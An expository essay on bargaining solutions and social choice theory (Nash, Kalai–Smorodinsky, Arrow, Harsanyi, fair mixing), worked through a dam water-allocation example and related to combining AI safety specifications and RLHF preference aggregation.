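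Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that with two parties, no reasonable rule picks the same outcome under every order-preserving change to their utility scales. Suppose a dam has two possible policies, one that scores 1 for the fishery and 0 for the farms, and one that does the reverse. With lotteries, the efficient outcomes are the pairs (s, 1 − s). If we replace the fishery's utility u with u² and the farms' utility v with 2v − v², both replacements preserve order between 0 and 1, and (s, 1 − s) becomes (s², 1 − s²). A fair coin toss, for example, moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75). A rule unaffected by the change must still choose the same lottery. But the feasible set is still the same triangle with the same fallback, so the rule must also choose the same point in it. The chosen s must therefore equal s², which leaves only 0 and 1. Either one party gets everything, or the rule gives up efficiency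 and picks the fallback.

With three parties the impossibility disappears. Shapley found a rule that picks the same outcome when any party's utilities are transformed by an increasing curve, and Kıbrıs (2012) showed which axioms single it out. The rule is built from the only three utility levels, one per party, for which any two parties can reach theirs together while the third stays at its fallback. A curve changes these levels in the same way as it changes the utilities of the options, so the rule still picks the same outcomes. Kıbrıs also showed that no rule with this invariance satisfies the rest of Nash's axioms in general. Zhang and Zhang judged that none of the proposed solutions had gained strong intuitive support.

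Their own proposal replaces utilities with demands written as logical formulas, which are closer to a specification. Each party ranks its demands by how firmly it would defend them, and the agreement keeps the highest-ranked demands that are consistent with each other. In one example, a husband wants a new car most and a wife wants an overseas trip most. They can have both only with a loan, and avoiding a loan is the wife's lowest-ranked demand, so the agreement drops that demand and keeps the car and the trip. Shapley's result does not apply because the solution depends on the logical content of the demands as well as on each party's ranking. The method suits yes-or-no clauses better than a quantity such as river flow, which can take any value.

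### Bargaining with directions only

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents a method for continuous quantities. It assumes that a mediator knows only the direction in which each party would most like to move from the current proposal. The mediator can estimate these directions by asking each party whether it prefers a slightly different proposal, and the party answers yes, no or indifferent. The mediator also needs each party's favourite proposal, which it can find through similar questions.

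Adding up the directions doesn't work. If one party wants to set a dial to 0 and the other wants 1, their directions cancel at every setting, and the process stops wherever it began. Gupta and colleagues therefore weight each direction by the party's distance from its favourite, so that parties who are far from what they want pull harder. Their Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS) repeats the step

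xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + αₖ · Σᵢ ‖xₖ − xᵢ*‖ · gᵢ(xₖ),

where xₖ is the current proposal, xᵢ* is party i's favourite, gᵢ is its preferred direction as an arrow of length 1, and αₖ is a step size that shrinks over time. On the dial, the process ends at 0.5.

Gupta and colleagues first prove that no procedure that uses only the parties' preferred directions can always find the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose the two parties' costs on the dial are x² and (x − 1)², and each has a cost of 1 if they don't agree. Both solutions are then at 0.5. Changing the first cost to x⁴ moves the Nash solution to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62. Every preferred direction stays the same, so a procedure that uses only directions can't tell the two cases apart.

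DiBS provably stops only where no small move would help every party. Its result stays the same if any party's utility scale is transformed by an increasing function, and it doesn't depend on the order of the parties. It also satisfies contraction independence if it has only one resting point. Convergence from any starting point requires strongly convex and smooth cost functions, which are roughly bowl-shaped, without flat stretches or kinks. Trained neural networks rarely have such cost functions.

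In one test, ten simulated agents chose positions on a plane, with half of them preferring to stay away from the other half. DiBS gave similar results to the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, even though those two had access to the full costs. When the experimenters squared the costs of half the agents (keeping the signs), the two classical solutions shifted in favour of those agents, but DiBS did not. In another test, ten investors shared a portfolio and the mediator had to estimate directions from comparisons. The median error stayed below 1 even with few questions, but on that scale an error of 1 is no better than the starting portfolio. Accuracy improved with more questions, and portfolios with more stocks required more of them.

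DiBS can give the same answer when one of two parties' utility scales is stretched unevenly, despite Shapley's result, because it uses distances between proposals as well as preferences. But those distances depend on how the decision is described, so the answer does too. Suppose the fishery wants a round outlet in the dam fully open and the farms want it shut. If the authority describes the outlet by its diameter, DiBS opens it to half the full diameter. If the authority uses area, DiBS opens it to half the full area, which is 71 per cent of the full diameter. Neither result would change if the fishery's survival depended on the water and the farms barely cared.

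*Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to training one neural network on several tasks, whose error scores can have very different scales. For costs that aren't bowl-shaped, the paper proves only that some subsequence of the proposals approaches a point from which no small change helps every task. The adapted method was competitive on standard vision and chemistry benchmarks, and did much better than other methods when the experimenters distorted some of the scores. Its simplest version takes a single step in each round, starting from a point where each task's best nearby point is equally far away. The distance weights then have no effect, which leaves the plain sum of directions that Gupta and colleagues had rejected as unfair.

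## Does bargaining escape Arrow's impossibility theorem?

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no procedure can turn people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting five conditions that each look modest. Bargaining rules start from utilities and a fallback instead of rankings, but using utilities isn't enough by itself to avoid the impossibility. Each of the four rules avoids it by giving up something specific.

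### Rankings that go in circles

Suppose three regulators rank the dam's policies from best to worst. The first ranks them Release, Split, Store. The second ranks them Split, Store, Release. The third dislikes compromises and ranks them Store, Release, Split. Two of the three prefer Release to Split, two prefer Split to Store, and two prefer Store to Release, so whichever policy the authority adopts, a majority would prefer another.

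Arrow asked whether any other procedure could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works whatever rankings people hold.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
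- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences the group always follows.
- Arrow's independence: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

With more than two options, no procedure meets all five. Majority voting fails social ordering, as the regulators found.

Arrow's independence is the least obvious condition. The Borda count violates it by giving points for each place in a ranking, such as 4 for first down to 1 for fourth. Suppose three regulators rank four policies. One ranks Release first and Split second, and the other two rank Split first and Release second. Split wins by 11 points to 10. If the first regulator then moves Split to last place, Release wins by 10 points to 9, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

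Nash's contraction independence concerns options that disappear while preferences stay the same, whereas Arrow's condition concerns preferences that change while the options stay the same. Arrow may have confused the two, since he defended his condition with the example of a candidate who dies after the vote, which removes an option.

One way to escape Arrow's theorem is to drop unrestricted domain. If the three policies lie on a line from most to least spring water, and every regulator likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people always produces a ranking. Only the third regulator breaks this pattern. If that regulator had ranked Split second, Split would have beaten both other policies. But when a controller also sets flood margins and power output, its policies can't be placed on a single line, and the authority can't forbid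 preferences that break the pattern.

### Why utilities alone do not help

Arrow allowed only rankings because he thought comparisons between people's utilities were meaningless. Amartya Sen extended the framework in 1970 to let people submit utilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that the impossibility still holds unless those utilities are comparable between people.

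The fishery rates Release at 1 and Split at 0.5. Since the zero and unit of its scale are arbitrary, it could multiply its ratings by 0.02 and add 0.98, which turns them into 1 and 0.99. In the same way, a change of scale can turn any two different numbers into any other two in the same order. If the group's ranking of Release and Split may depend only on the parties' ratings of those two policies, and must not change when a party changes its scale, then it can depend only on which of the two each party prefers. That is the information Arrow started with, so his theorem applies again.

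Utilities for three options carry more information than utilities for two, because Split stays exactly halfway between Store and Release however the fishery rescales its figures. But a rule that uses this fact to rank Release against Split depends on Store, which Arrow's independence condition forbids. A rule that respects individual preferences and has no dictator must therefore either compare the parties' utilities or let other options affect how it ranks a pair.

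Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's result would still hold if the group, like its members, expressed its preferences as a utility function over lotteries. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved this for continuous procedures, meaning roughly those in which small changes in individual utilities don't make the group's utilities jump. The impossibility fails without continuity, but discontinuous procedures are of little use for safety specifications, because a verifier's probabilities are estimates and a small error in one of them should not overturn the group's ranking.

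Picking one outcome and leaving the rest unranked also does not help a bargaining solution escape Arrow's theorem. Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for procedures that return only a winner or a set of acceptable options.

We can also relax social ordering slightly by requiring the group's strict preferences to be consistent, but not its ties. Allan Gibbard showed that every procedure that meets Arrow's other conditions then gives each member of some set of people a veto. If both the fishery and the farms had a veto, the group could never rank Release, Split and Store, because the parties disagree about every pair.

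### What each rule gives up

The four rules escape in different ways:

| Rule | Compares one party's gains with another's? | Other options that affect how it ranks two policies |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | None |
| Egalitarian | Yes | The fallback |
| Nash | No | The fallback |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | No | The fallback and each party's best option |

The utilitarian rule keeps Arrow's independence because the totals for Release and Split depend only on the parties' utilities for those two policies. It requires comparing a point for the farms with a point for the fishery, but not deciding which party is better off overall. The egalitarian rule departs further from Arrow's conditions, because it compares gains between parties and those gains depend on the fallback. A version that ranked policies by the utility of the worst-off party, instead of by gains, would keep Arrow's independence.

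The Nash solution makes no comparisons between parties, so it has to violate Arrow's independence condition. For example, Split gives the fishery 0.5 and the farms 0.4, while the pulsed policy Timed gives them 0.8 and 0.3. With a fallback of 0 for both, Timed has the larger product, 0.24 against 0.2. If better climate data then show that the present schedule, which is the fallback, would meet the farms' requirement one year in five, the farms' gains shrink to 0.2 under Split and 0.1 under Timed. Split now has the larger product, 0.1 against 0.08, even though neither party's figures for Split or Timed have changed.

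The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also breaks it, because that solution depends on the best outcome each party could get. Banning Release lowered the fishery's best outcome, which shifted the solution towards the farms. The same shift would happen if Release stayed available but biologists found that it washes away the spawning beds and is no better for the fish than Split. A finding about one policy can therefore change how the rule ranks two others.

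How much this matters depends on whether the other options deserve to count. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objected that Arrow's condition excludes options that are relevant in the ordinary sense. In the 2000 American election, the condition requires the public's ranking of Al Gore against George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. The fallback at the dam is plainly relevant, because it is what the parties will get if the talks fail. The case for Release is weaker, since the farms would never agree to it. So the Nash solution's violation of Arrow's independence is easier to defend than one that depends on Release.

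Bargaining still creates an incentive to lie about the fallback. With Timed available and a fallback of 0, the Nash solution gives the farms 0.3 and the fishery 0.8. If the farms persuade the authority that their fallback, the present schedule, would give them 0.2, the solution becomes a lottery that picks Timed two times in three and Store otherwise. The farms then get 0.4 and the fishery gets 0.533. The authority should therefore estimate the fallback itself.

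### A fixed reference point

The fallback in a negotiation depends on the law, the parties' strength and who has to act first. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, replaced the fallback with a fixed "origin", an option that is one of the worst possible for everyone in the society. They set out criteria that a reasonable welfare function should satisfy and proved that the product of everyone's gains above the origin satisfies them.

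The origin adds a third utility to those of the two options, so each party's gains can be compared as a ratio that doesn't depend on its units. With the origin at 0, the farms gain three-quarters as much under Timed as under Split, and the fishery gains 1.6 times as much. Multiplying these ratios gives 1.2, which is above 1, so Timed ranks higher. Nobody has to compare the parties' utilities, but everyone has to agree on the origin, and the procedure covers only societies in which an option can serve as the origin.

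For a dam, a natural candidate for the origin is a collapse that ruins everybody. But an origin that bad makes the function behave almost like a plain sum. Suppose both parties rate a collapse at −9, on scales where their requirement failing is 0 and holding is 1. Release then scores 10 × 9 = 90, Split 9.5 × 9.4 = 89.3 and Store 9 × 9.6 = 86.4. The function picks Release, as the plain sum does, and the farms get nothing. When the origin is far below all the ordinary options, moving between those options changes each party's gain by only a small percentage, and combining small percentage changes by multiplication is nearly the same as adding them.

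How much each party fears the collapse also affects how much its other interests count. If the fishery rates the collapse at −9 and the farms rate it at −1, Store scores 14.4, Split 13.3 and Release 10. Store wins, and the fishery loses the whole dispute over water because it fears a collapse more than the farms do, even though neither party wants one. An origin that suits ranking risks of disaster may therefore be a poor choice for sharing water.

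Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objected that under this function a tiny change for someone with very low welfare can outweigh enormous changes for others. If a third party's gain rises from 0.001 to 0.003, the product triples, enough to justify cutting the gains of both the fishery and the farms by 40 per cent. A defender of the function can reply that calling a change "tiny" already compares one person's welfare with another's. That reply is weak when the gains are measured as probabilities of meeting a requirement, because two extra good years in a thousand are clearly very few.

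### Harsanyi's theorem and fixed weights

Ng drew on Harsanyi's work on rational choice under risk to argue that social welfare should be linear in individual welfare. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem shows that if a group ranks lotteries by expected utility and respects unanimity, it must rank them by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The dam example shows how the theorem works. One lottery picks Release with probability 3/7 and Store with probability 4/7. Another picks Split with probability 6/7 and otherwise leaves the parties without an agreement. Both lotteries give the fishery 0.429 and the farms 0.343 in expectation, so both parties are indifferent between them, and a group that respects unanimity must be too. Suppose the group values no agreement at 0, Release at 1 and Store at 0.9. The first lottery is then worth 6.6/7 to the group, so Split must be worth 1.1 for the second to be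 worth the same. The group's values for no agreement, Release and Store therefore determine its value for Split, which equals the weighted sum that counts a point for the fishery as 1 and a point for the farms as 1.5.

The product of gains can't satisfy this requirement. The product is 0 for Release, Store and no agreement, so the requirement would make it 0 for Split too, but it is 0.2. Harsanyi's conditions require the same weights for every decision, whereas the weights implicit in the Nash solution change with the options.

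Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with Sen's result, even though it reaches a sum without comparing anyone's utilities, because it considers a single set of individual preferences. If the farms doubled their figures, the theorem would still hold with half the weight on the farms. But it does not determine how the weights should change if the parties' preferences change, and whoever sets the weights is making the comparison that Arrow rejected. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining someone who does not know which member of society she will turn out to be.

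A specification process should care about breaking Harsanyi's conditions if it will apply its rule repeatedly. Suppose the authority has only Release and Store, uses the Nash solution, tosses a fair coin and gets Release. If it applies the rule again the next morning, Release has a Nash product of 0 and a new toss has a Nash product of 0.15, so it should toss again. The same happens after every toss. The authority can stop this by treating the toss as part of the policy it certifies, so that the controller draws its random number once and keeps to it. But each time engineers update the controller and ask for a new certificate, someone must remember that the toss has already happened and the farms lost it.

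The violation matters less for a single decision about a whole policy. A process that relies on worst-case guarantees already departs from expected utility, so Harsanyi's theorem is no special reason for it to reject the Nash solution.

The theorem also assumes that everyone holds the same beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two parties, perhaps nations, that jointly build a machine but disagree about how the world works. Suppose the fishery is 80 per cent sure that the coming winter will be wet, the farms are 80 per cent sure that it will be dry, and both want the same reserve of water. Both would like a deal that gives the reserve to the fishery after a wet winter and to the farms after a dry one, since each expects to get the water with probability 0.8. An authority with one forecast and fixed weights has no reason to insist on this deal. With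 unequal weights, it gives the reserve to the favoured party whether the winter is wet or dry. With equal weights, it is indifferent between the deal and a coin toss, although both parties prefer the deal.

Critch proved that an efficient policy must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and must give more weight over time to the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed. If the weights start equal, a wet winter multiplies the fishery's weight by 0.8 and the farms' by 0.2, the probabilities they each gave to a wet winter, so the fishery then counts four times as much as the farms. After three wet winters with the same forecasts, it would count 64 times as much.

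Both parties would willingly sign such a deal, each expecting to gain. But it is an alarming way to merge safety specifications, because farms with a bad forecaster could lose nearly all their protection. Critch also assumes that the parties fully know each other's beliefs and no longer revise their own in response. If the fishery and the farms have different world models, the authority will have to choose between efficiency as judged by the parties' own beliefs and a minimum level of protection that holds even when a party's forecasts fail.

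### Arrow's theorem in the debate over AI alignment

In AI research, the theorem comes up mostly in discussions of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards the answers people prefer when comparing its outputs. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, a student essay by Reddy, describes two opposing views. Mishra argued in 2023, using Arrow's theorem and one by Sen, that no democratic voting rule can align a single system with everyone, and that developers should build smaller models for groups of like-minded users. Korinek and Balwit answered this kind of pessimism by arguing that society can still agree on part of a ranking, for example that loss of life is bad, and that AI systems can fall back on fundamental rights where people truly disagree.

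Mishra's conclusion holds only under Arrow's other conditions. Like-minded users avoid the theorem because their preferences are similar, which amounts to dropping the condition of unrestricted domain. This works better for chatbots than for dams, because the fishery and the farms must share a gate. Korinek and Balwit's partial ranking resembles discarding policies with too high a flood risk before the parties bargain, and it does not resolve the dispute over water.

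Their appeal to rights runs into Sen's other theorem, on the Paretian liberal. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives his example of a prude, a lewd person and a controversial book. The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than have the lewd person read it. The lewd person would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each decides about his own reading, only the lewd person reads the book, yet both would prefer that only the prude read it. Bargaining handles this case by treating the rights as a fallback, which each person can insist on unless they agree on something both like better.

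Conitzer and colleagues draw a more practical lesson from Arrow's theorem. They conclude that developers must weaken Arrow's independence condition to combine rankings without dictators or vetoes, and many methods do so. The choice of method can then change the winner. In their example, 23 voters rank three options. The Borda count puts C first. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, puts A first. A third method, which resolves a majority cycle by ignoring the narrowest victory in it, puts B first.

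Developers may already be making this choice without noticing. The Stanford chapter shows that direct preference optimisation, a common way to train a language model on people's comparisons, raises the probability of each answer according to its Borda score under idealised assumptions. The training therefore violates Arrow's independence condition, because the model's ranking of any two answers depends on which other answers people saw. The chapter adds that in practice the comparisons are often sampled unevenly, in which case the method may not match any recognised voting rule.

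*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) shows that the standard statistical method for turning comparisons into a linear reward function can rank b above a even if everyone ranks a above b. The method can also contradict the majority's ranking when that ranking is consistent and some linear reward function would reproduce it. Arrow's theorem does not force either failure, and the paper describes another rule that avoids both. The standard method treats disagreement as noise around a single true answer, so it is least suitable when people hold different values.

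By 2026, the focus had shifted to which conditions a given system meets. Bachmann and colleagues model a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a procedure that takes in stakeholders' preferences and returns a decision, and they use axioms to evaluate how it responds. They apply the same approach to earlier steps, including whether to build the system at all, which data to collect and what objective to train it on, but they don't recommend a particular mechanism for any of them. The water authority could test a finished controller this way by changing the farms' reported fallback, or the fishery's opinion of a policy that nobody will run, and checking whether the water allocation changes.

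## What changes with thousands of parties?

The dam example has mostly had two parties so far. An AI system that serves a whole country may have millions, and most of them will agree about most things. The rules then differ mainly in how they treat the few who disagree with everybody else.

### Ninety-nine against one

Suppose a hundred parties must choose between two policies, P and Q. Ninety-nine accept only P, and the other accepts only Q. The authority may choose by lottery, and a party's utility is the probability that the authority adopts the policy it accepts. Without an agreement, everyone gets 0. If the lottery picks P with probability p, the ninety-nine get p each and the lone party gets 1 − p.

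The utilitarian total is 99p + (1 − p), which grows with p, so the rule picks P for certain. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, every party's ideal is 1, so equal fractions require p = 1 − p, and P gets 0.5. The egalitarian rule also arrives at 0.5, because that makes the smaller of p and 1 − p as large as possible. The Nash solution maximises

p⁹⁹ × (1 − p).

The logarithm of this is 99 ln p + ln(1 − p), and its slope is 99/p − 1/(1 − p). The slope is 0 when 99(1 − p) = p, so p = 0.99. The table shows how the lone party's probability changes with the number of parties on the other side.

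| Parties that accept only P | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tie | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 9,999 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

The same pattern holds for any number of groups that each accept only their own policy. The utilitarian rule gives all the probability to the largest group. The Nash solution gives each group a probability equal to its share of the parties, because it maximises the sum of each group's size times the logarithm of its probability. The other two rules give k groups 1/k each, whatever their sizes, so a single party with a new demand gets as much as the majority.

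Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) prove in *Fair mixing* that the Nash result holds even if the members of a group disagree about the details. Each group settles its internal dispute as if the other groups did not exist, and its share of the probability stays the same. The egalitarian rule lacks this property. If three parties each want a different policy, it gives each policy 1/3. If two of them come to agree, the probability of the third party's policy rises to 1/2, although nothing about that party has changed.

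Whether 0.01 or 0.5 is the better answer for the lone party depends on how badly P would harm it, which none of these numbers measure. If P would poison the party's well, even 0.5 is too little protection, and the verifier should discard P before anyone bargains. If the party merely dislikes the colour of the control room, 0.5 is far too much. The answer also depends on what the probability stands for, which in *Fair mixing* can be a lottery, a division of time or a division of money. Running Q on one day in a hundred is an ordinary compromise, but a 1 per cent chance of running Q for ever leaves the lone party with a 99 per cent chance of getting nothing.

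### What groups can count on

Economists have studied this kind of problem, where each party accepts or rejects each option. The weakest guarantee they consider, individual fair share, gives each of n parties a utility of at least 1/n. A stronger one ensures that if s parties have identical preferences, each gets at least s/n. The strongest, core fair share, is based on a hypothetical in which each group controls a share of the total probability proportional to its size. A rule meets this guarantee if no group could use its share on a lottery of its own choosing and make some members better off without making any worse off.

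In an example from *Fair mixing*, one party accepts only option A, a second accepts A and B, a third accepts only B, and a fourth accepts only C. If a rule gives A and B probability 0.35 each and C 0.3, the first three parties get 0.35, 0.7 and 0.35. They make up three-quarters of the parties, and if they split three-quarters of the probability equally between A and B, they would get 0.375, 0.75 and 0.375. The Nash solution gives them exactly that and leaves C with 0.25. The egalitarian rule gives each option 1/3, so the first three parties again get less than they could by splitting their share.

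The Nash solution always passes this test. As in the dam example, if we divide each party's utility by what it gets at the Nash outcome, the ratios add up to at most n, the number of parties, at any feasible outcome. Suppose s parties could all do better by controlling s/n of the probability. If they controlled all of it, each would get more than n/s times its Nash utility, so their ratios alone would add up to more than n, which is impossible.

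A party may lie about what it accepts. Bogomolnaia and colleagues showed in 2003 that the utilitarian rule is efficient and strategyproof (no party benefits from lying), but that no rule with both properties can guarantee everyone 1/n. They conjectured that no such rule can guarantee everyone anything above 0. According to *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026), Brandl and colleagues proved this conjecture in 2021.

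One response is to give up some efficiency. The conditional utilitarian rule gives each party 1/n of the probability and assigns it to whichever of the party's accepted options has the most supporters overall, splitting it equally in a tie. With 99 parties against one, the result is again 0.99 and 0.01, and no party gains by lying. But suppose that of five parties, one accepts B and D, one C and D, one only D, one A and B, and one A and C. The rule gives A 0.2, B and C 0.1 each, and D 0.6. Moving B's 0.1 to A and C's 0.1 to D would help the party that accepts only D and hurt nobody. *Fair mixing* bounds the loss by showing that, with 1,000 parties, no other lottery could give every party more than about 3.7 times as much as this rule does.

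The other response is to accept some lying and measure how much a party can gain from it. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen prove that under the Nash solution a party can at most double its utility by lying, however many parties and options there are. This holds for yes-or-no preferences and for a much wider class. Under the egalitarian rule, the factor by which a party can multiply its utility grows with the number of options. In one example, two parties accept only A, three accept A and B, one accepts B and C, and one accepts only C. The egalitarian rule gives A and C 0.5 each. If the party that accepts B and C claims to accept only B, all three options get 1/3, and its real utility rises from 0.5 to 0.667.

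Under both rules, some party could gain by lying in almost every simulated case, but the gains were never large under the Nash solution. Doubling its utility would still be a large gain for a party that gets 0.4 by reporting honestly. One party among thousands would go from 0.0001 to at most 0.0002, and it would need to know what the others reported to find the right lie.

| Rule | Every party gets at least 1/n | Like-minded groups get at least their proportion | Core fair share | Efficient | Largest gain from lying |
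|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No | No | No | Yes | None |
| Conditional utilitarian | Yes | Yes | No | No | None |
| Nash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubles utility |
| Egalitarian | Yes | No | No | Yes | Multiple grows with the number of options |

The egalitarian row also applies to the lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because in this setting every party's ideal is 1 and the two rules coincide.

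### The cost in total satisfaction

Fair shares lower total utility. With ninety-nine parties against one, the total is 99 under the utilitarian rule, 98.02 under the Nash solution and 50 under the egalitarian rule. *Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice* (Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron, 2020) shows that with m options, no rule that guarantees each of n parties a utility of 1/n can guarantee more than 2/√m of the largest possible total. The Nash solution and the conditional utilitarian rule come close to that limit, while the egalitarian rule guarantees only 1/m of the largest possible total.

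The worst cases involve many parties who each insist on something different. Suppose 10 parties accept the same policy and 100 others each accept only a policy of their own. Choosing the shared policy gives the best total utility, 10. Guaranteeing everyone 1/110 forces the authority to put 100/110 of the probability on the other 100 policies, and the total falls to 1.82. For the egalitarian rule, a bad case is 10,000 parties who accept one policy and nine who each accept only their own. Each of the ten policies gets a probability of 0.1, so the 10,000 parties lose 90 per cent of their utility.

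The rules came much closer to the best total in simulated populations than in the worst cases. Michorzewski and colleagues generated preferences for up to 1,000 voters in three ways, one of which placed voters and projects at random points on a square and had each voter approve the nearest few. With 1,000 voters and 10 or 50 projects, the conditional utilitarian rule averaged between 92 and 99 per cent of the best total, the Nash solution between 85 and 97 per cent, and the egalitarian rule between 72 and 97 per cent. The lowest single results were 70, 66 and 49 per cent respectively. These voters often approved several projects, which leaves room for compromise. Parties with strict safety requirements may be more like the single-minded voters in the worst cases.

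*Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2020) uses the same n − 1 against 1 example, but measures how much proportional shares reduce the utility of the worst-off party. With a hundred parties, that utility falls from 0.5 to 0.01, a loss of 98 per cent. Neither calculation can settle which rule is better, because each measures the loss by the goal of one of the rules.

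Michorzewski and colleagues study rules that apply a curve to each utility before adding. With no curve this is the utilitarian rule, and with the logarithm it is the Nash solution. With the square root, the ninety-nine get 0.9999 and the lone party about 0.0001. Minimising the sum of 1/utility instead gives the lone party about 0.09. An authority that finds 0.01 too little and 0.5 too much can therefore choose a rule that gives almost any share between them. Such a rule would lack the proportional guarantee for groups, which only the logarithm provides within this family, and strategyproofness, which only the plain sum provides.

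### Zero gains and tiny gains

The product of gains can fail in a large population because of a single resident. Suppose one resident will accept nothing except the removal of the dam, and no available policy removes it. That resident's gain is 0 under every policy, so every product is 0 and the Nash solution ranks all outcomes equally, including no agreement.

The standard fix is to leave out parties that no policy can help and multiply the gains of the rest. *Fair mixing* excludes anyone who dislikes every option. If the fallback is 0 for everyone, this is enough when the authority may use lotteries, because an even lottery over all the policies gives each remaining party something. Without lotteries, P and Q each leave some remaining party with 0, so both products are 0. A common extension first maximises the number of parties who gain anything, then the product of their gains. Here it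 picks P, so the lone party fares no better than under the utilitarian rule.

A simpler fix, adding a small constant to every gain so that no factor is ever 0, can take away most of a lone party's share. In the example, adding 0.01 moves P's probability from 0.99 to 0.9998, so the lone party loses 98 per cent of its share. Any constant above 1/98 gives P everything. With a million parties, a constant of one in a million would remove almost all of a lone objector's share, and a number that small could go unnoticed in the code. The constant also breaks scale invariance, because it has a larger effect on a party that reports small numbers.

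Leaving parties out creates a sudden jump as well. If the engineers find a policy that gives the resident a probability of 0.001, she goes from no influence to a great deal. Doubling her gain to 0.002 doubles the product, which is enough to justify cutting each of 99 other parties by a fraction x, where

2 × (1 − x)⁹⁹ = 1.

This gives x ≈ 0.007. If the others had 0.5 each, they would fall to about 0.4965, giving up about 0.35 in total so that she could gain 0.001. This is Ng's objection to the product on a larger scale. The product can fairly be defended when there is only one such party, because the total loss stays near 0.35 however many others share it, and a million of them would not notice. But with a hundred parties at 0.001, the product would justify halving what the other 99 have to double what those hundred have, and a large population may well contain a hundred people whom the system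 can barely help.

A verifier may also be unable to tell a gain of 0.001 from one of 0.002, and under the Nash solution that error matters as much as mistaking 0.25 for 0.5. An authority with thousands of parties should therefore check the smallest gains most carefully, or agree in advance on a threshold below which it treats a party as impossible to help, though this sacrifices the parties just below the threshold.

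### Joining, leaving and copying

Some axioms compare negotiations that have different sets of parties. One of them, consistency, requires that if some parties leave with what the agreement gives them and the rest apply the same rule to what remains, nobody's result changes.

Suppose three villages share a day's water, each village's utility is the fraction it gets, and the first village can't use more than half. The Nash solution gives each a third. If the third village takes its share and leaves, the Nash solution still divides the remaining two-thirds equally. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the villages 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If the third village leaves with its 0.4, the most the second could get falls from 1 to 0.6, while the most the first could get remains 0.5. Applying the rule again gives the first village 0.273 and the second 0.327, so the first has a reason to reopen the deal.

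The product is consistent because the gains of the parties who have left are fixed numbers, and multiplying every option's score by the same number doesn't change which one is best. Lensberg (1988), in *Stability and the Nash solution*, showed that consistency can replace contraction independence. Together with efficiency, scale invariance and equal treatment of the parties, it singles out the Nash solution. Thomson later examined how robust the result is when the number of possible parties has an upper limit. Lensberg's result gives anyone who dislikes contraction independence a separate argument for the same rule. Consistency also means that regional offices could recheck their own part of a national agreement without changing it.

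Thomson had earlier proposed a different condition, population monotonicity. If newcomers arrive and bring no new options, none of the original parties should benefit, since everyone ought to share the burden of accommodating them. Combined with scale invariance and a few standard conditions, it singles out the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Replacing scale invariance with contraction independence singles out the egalitarian rule. The Nash solution violates population monotonicity. If one party favors P and another favors Q, the Nash solution gives each policy a probability of 0.5. If a third party arrives that accepts only P, the probability of P rises to 2/3 and the first party benefits.

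Many people would call that a merit. *Fair mixing* proposes nearly the opposite requirement, that joining should make every party strictly better off unless it already had everything it wanted. The egalitarian rule fails this requirement because a party can't change the result by joining if another party already represents its views. The disagreement is over whether the number of people who hold a position should matter. It does under the Nash solution, but not under the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules.

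Parties can exploit either rule by splitting into branches. If the lone party splits into 99 identical branches, the Nash solution raises Q from 0.01 to 0.5. The egalitarian rule is immune to identical copies, as Michorzewski and colleagues point out, but not to slightly different ones. Nine branches that each insist on a different version of Q would push P down to 0.1 and get a combined 0.9, compared with a combined 0.083 under the Nash solution. An authority using the Nash solution can guard against splitting by fixing each group's weight in advance, so that new branches divide the old weight. Under the egalitarian rule, it would have to judge which demands are really different, which is harder.

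### Equal fractions and the satisfied party

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is no longer always fully efficient when a third party joins, as the rowing club example showed. Alvin Roth proved in 1979 that with three or more parties, no rule can be efficient, treat parties symmetrically and satisfy individual monotonicity all at once.

A three-party example shows why. Policy P satisfies parties 1 and 3, and policy Q satisfies parties 2 and 3, so any efficient lottery between them satisfies party 3 with probability 1. Adding a policy R that satisfies parties 1 and 2 puts all three parties in identical positions, so a symmetric and efficient rule must then give each of them 2/3. Individual monotonicity forbids party 3's drop from 1 to 2/3, because adding R only expanded the options and left everyone's ideal at 1.

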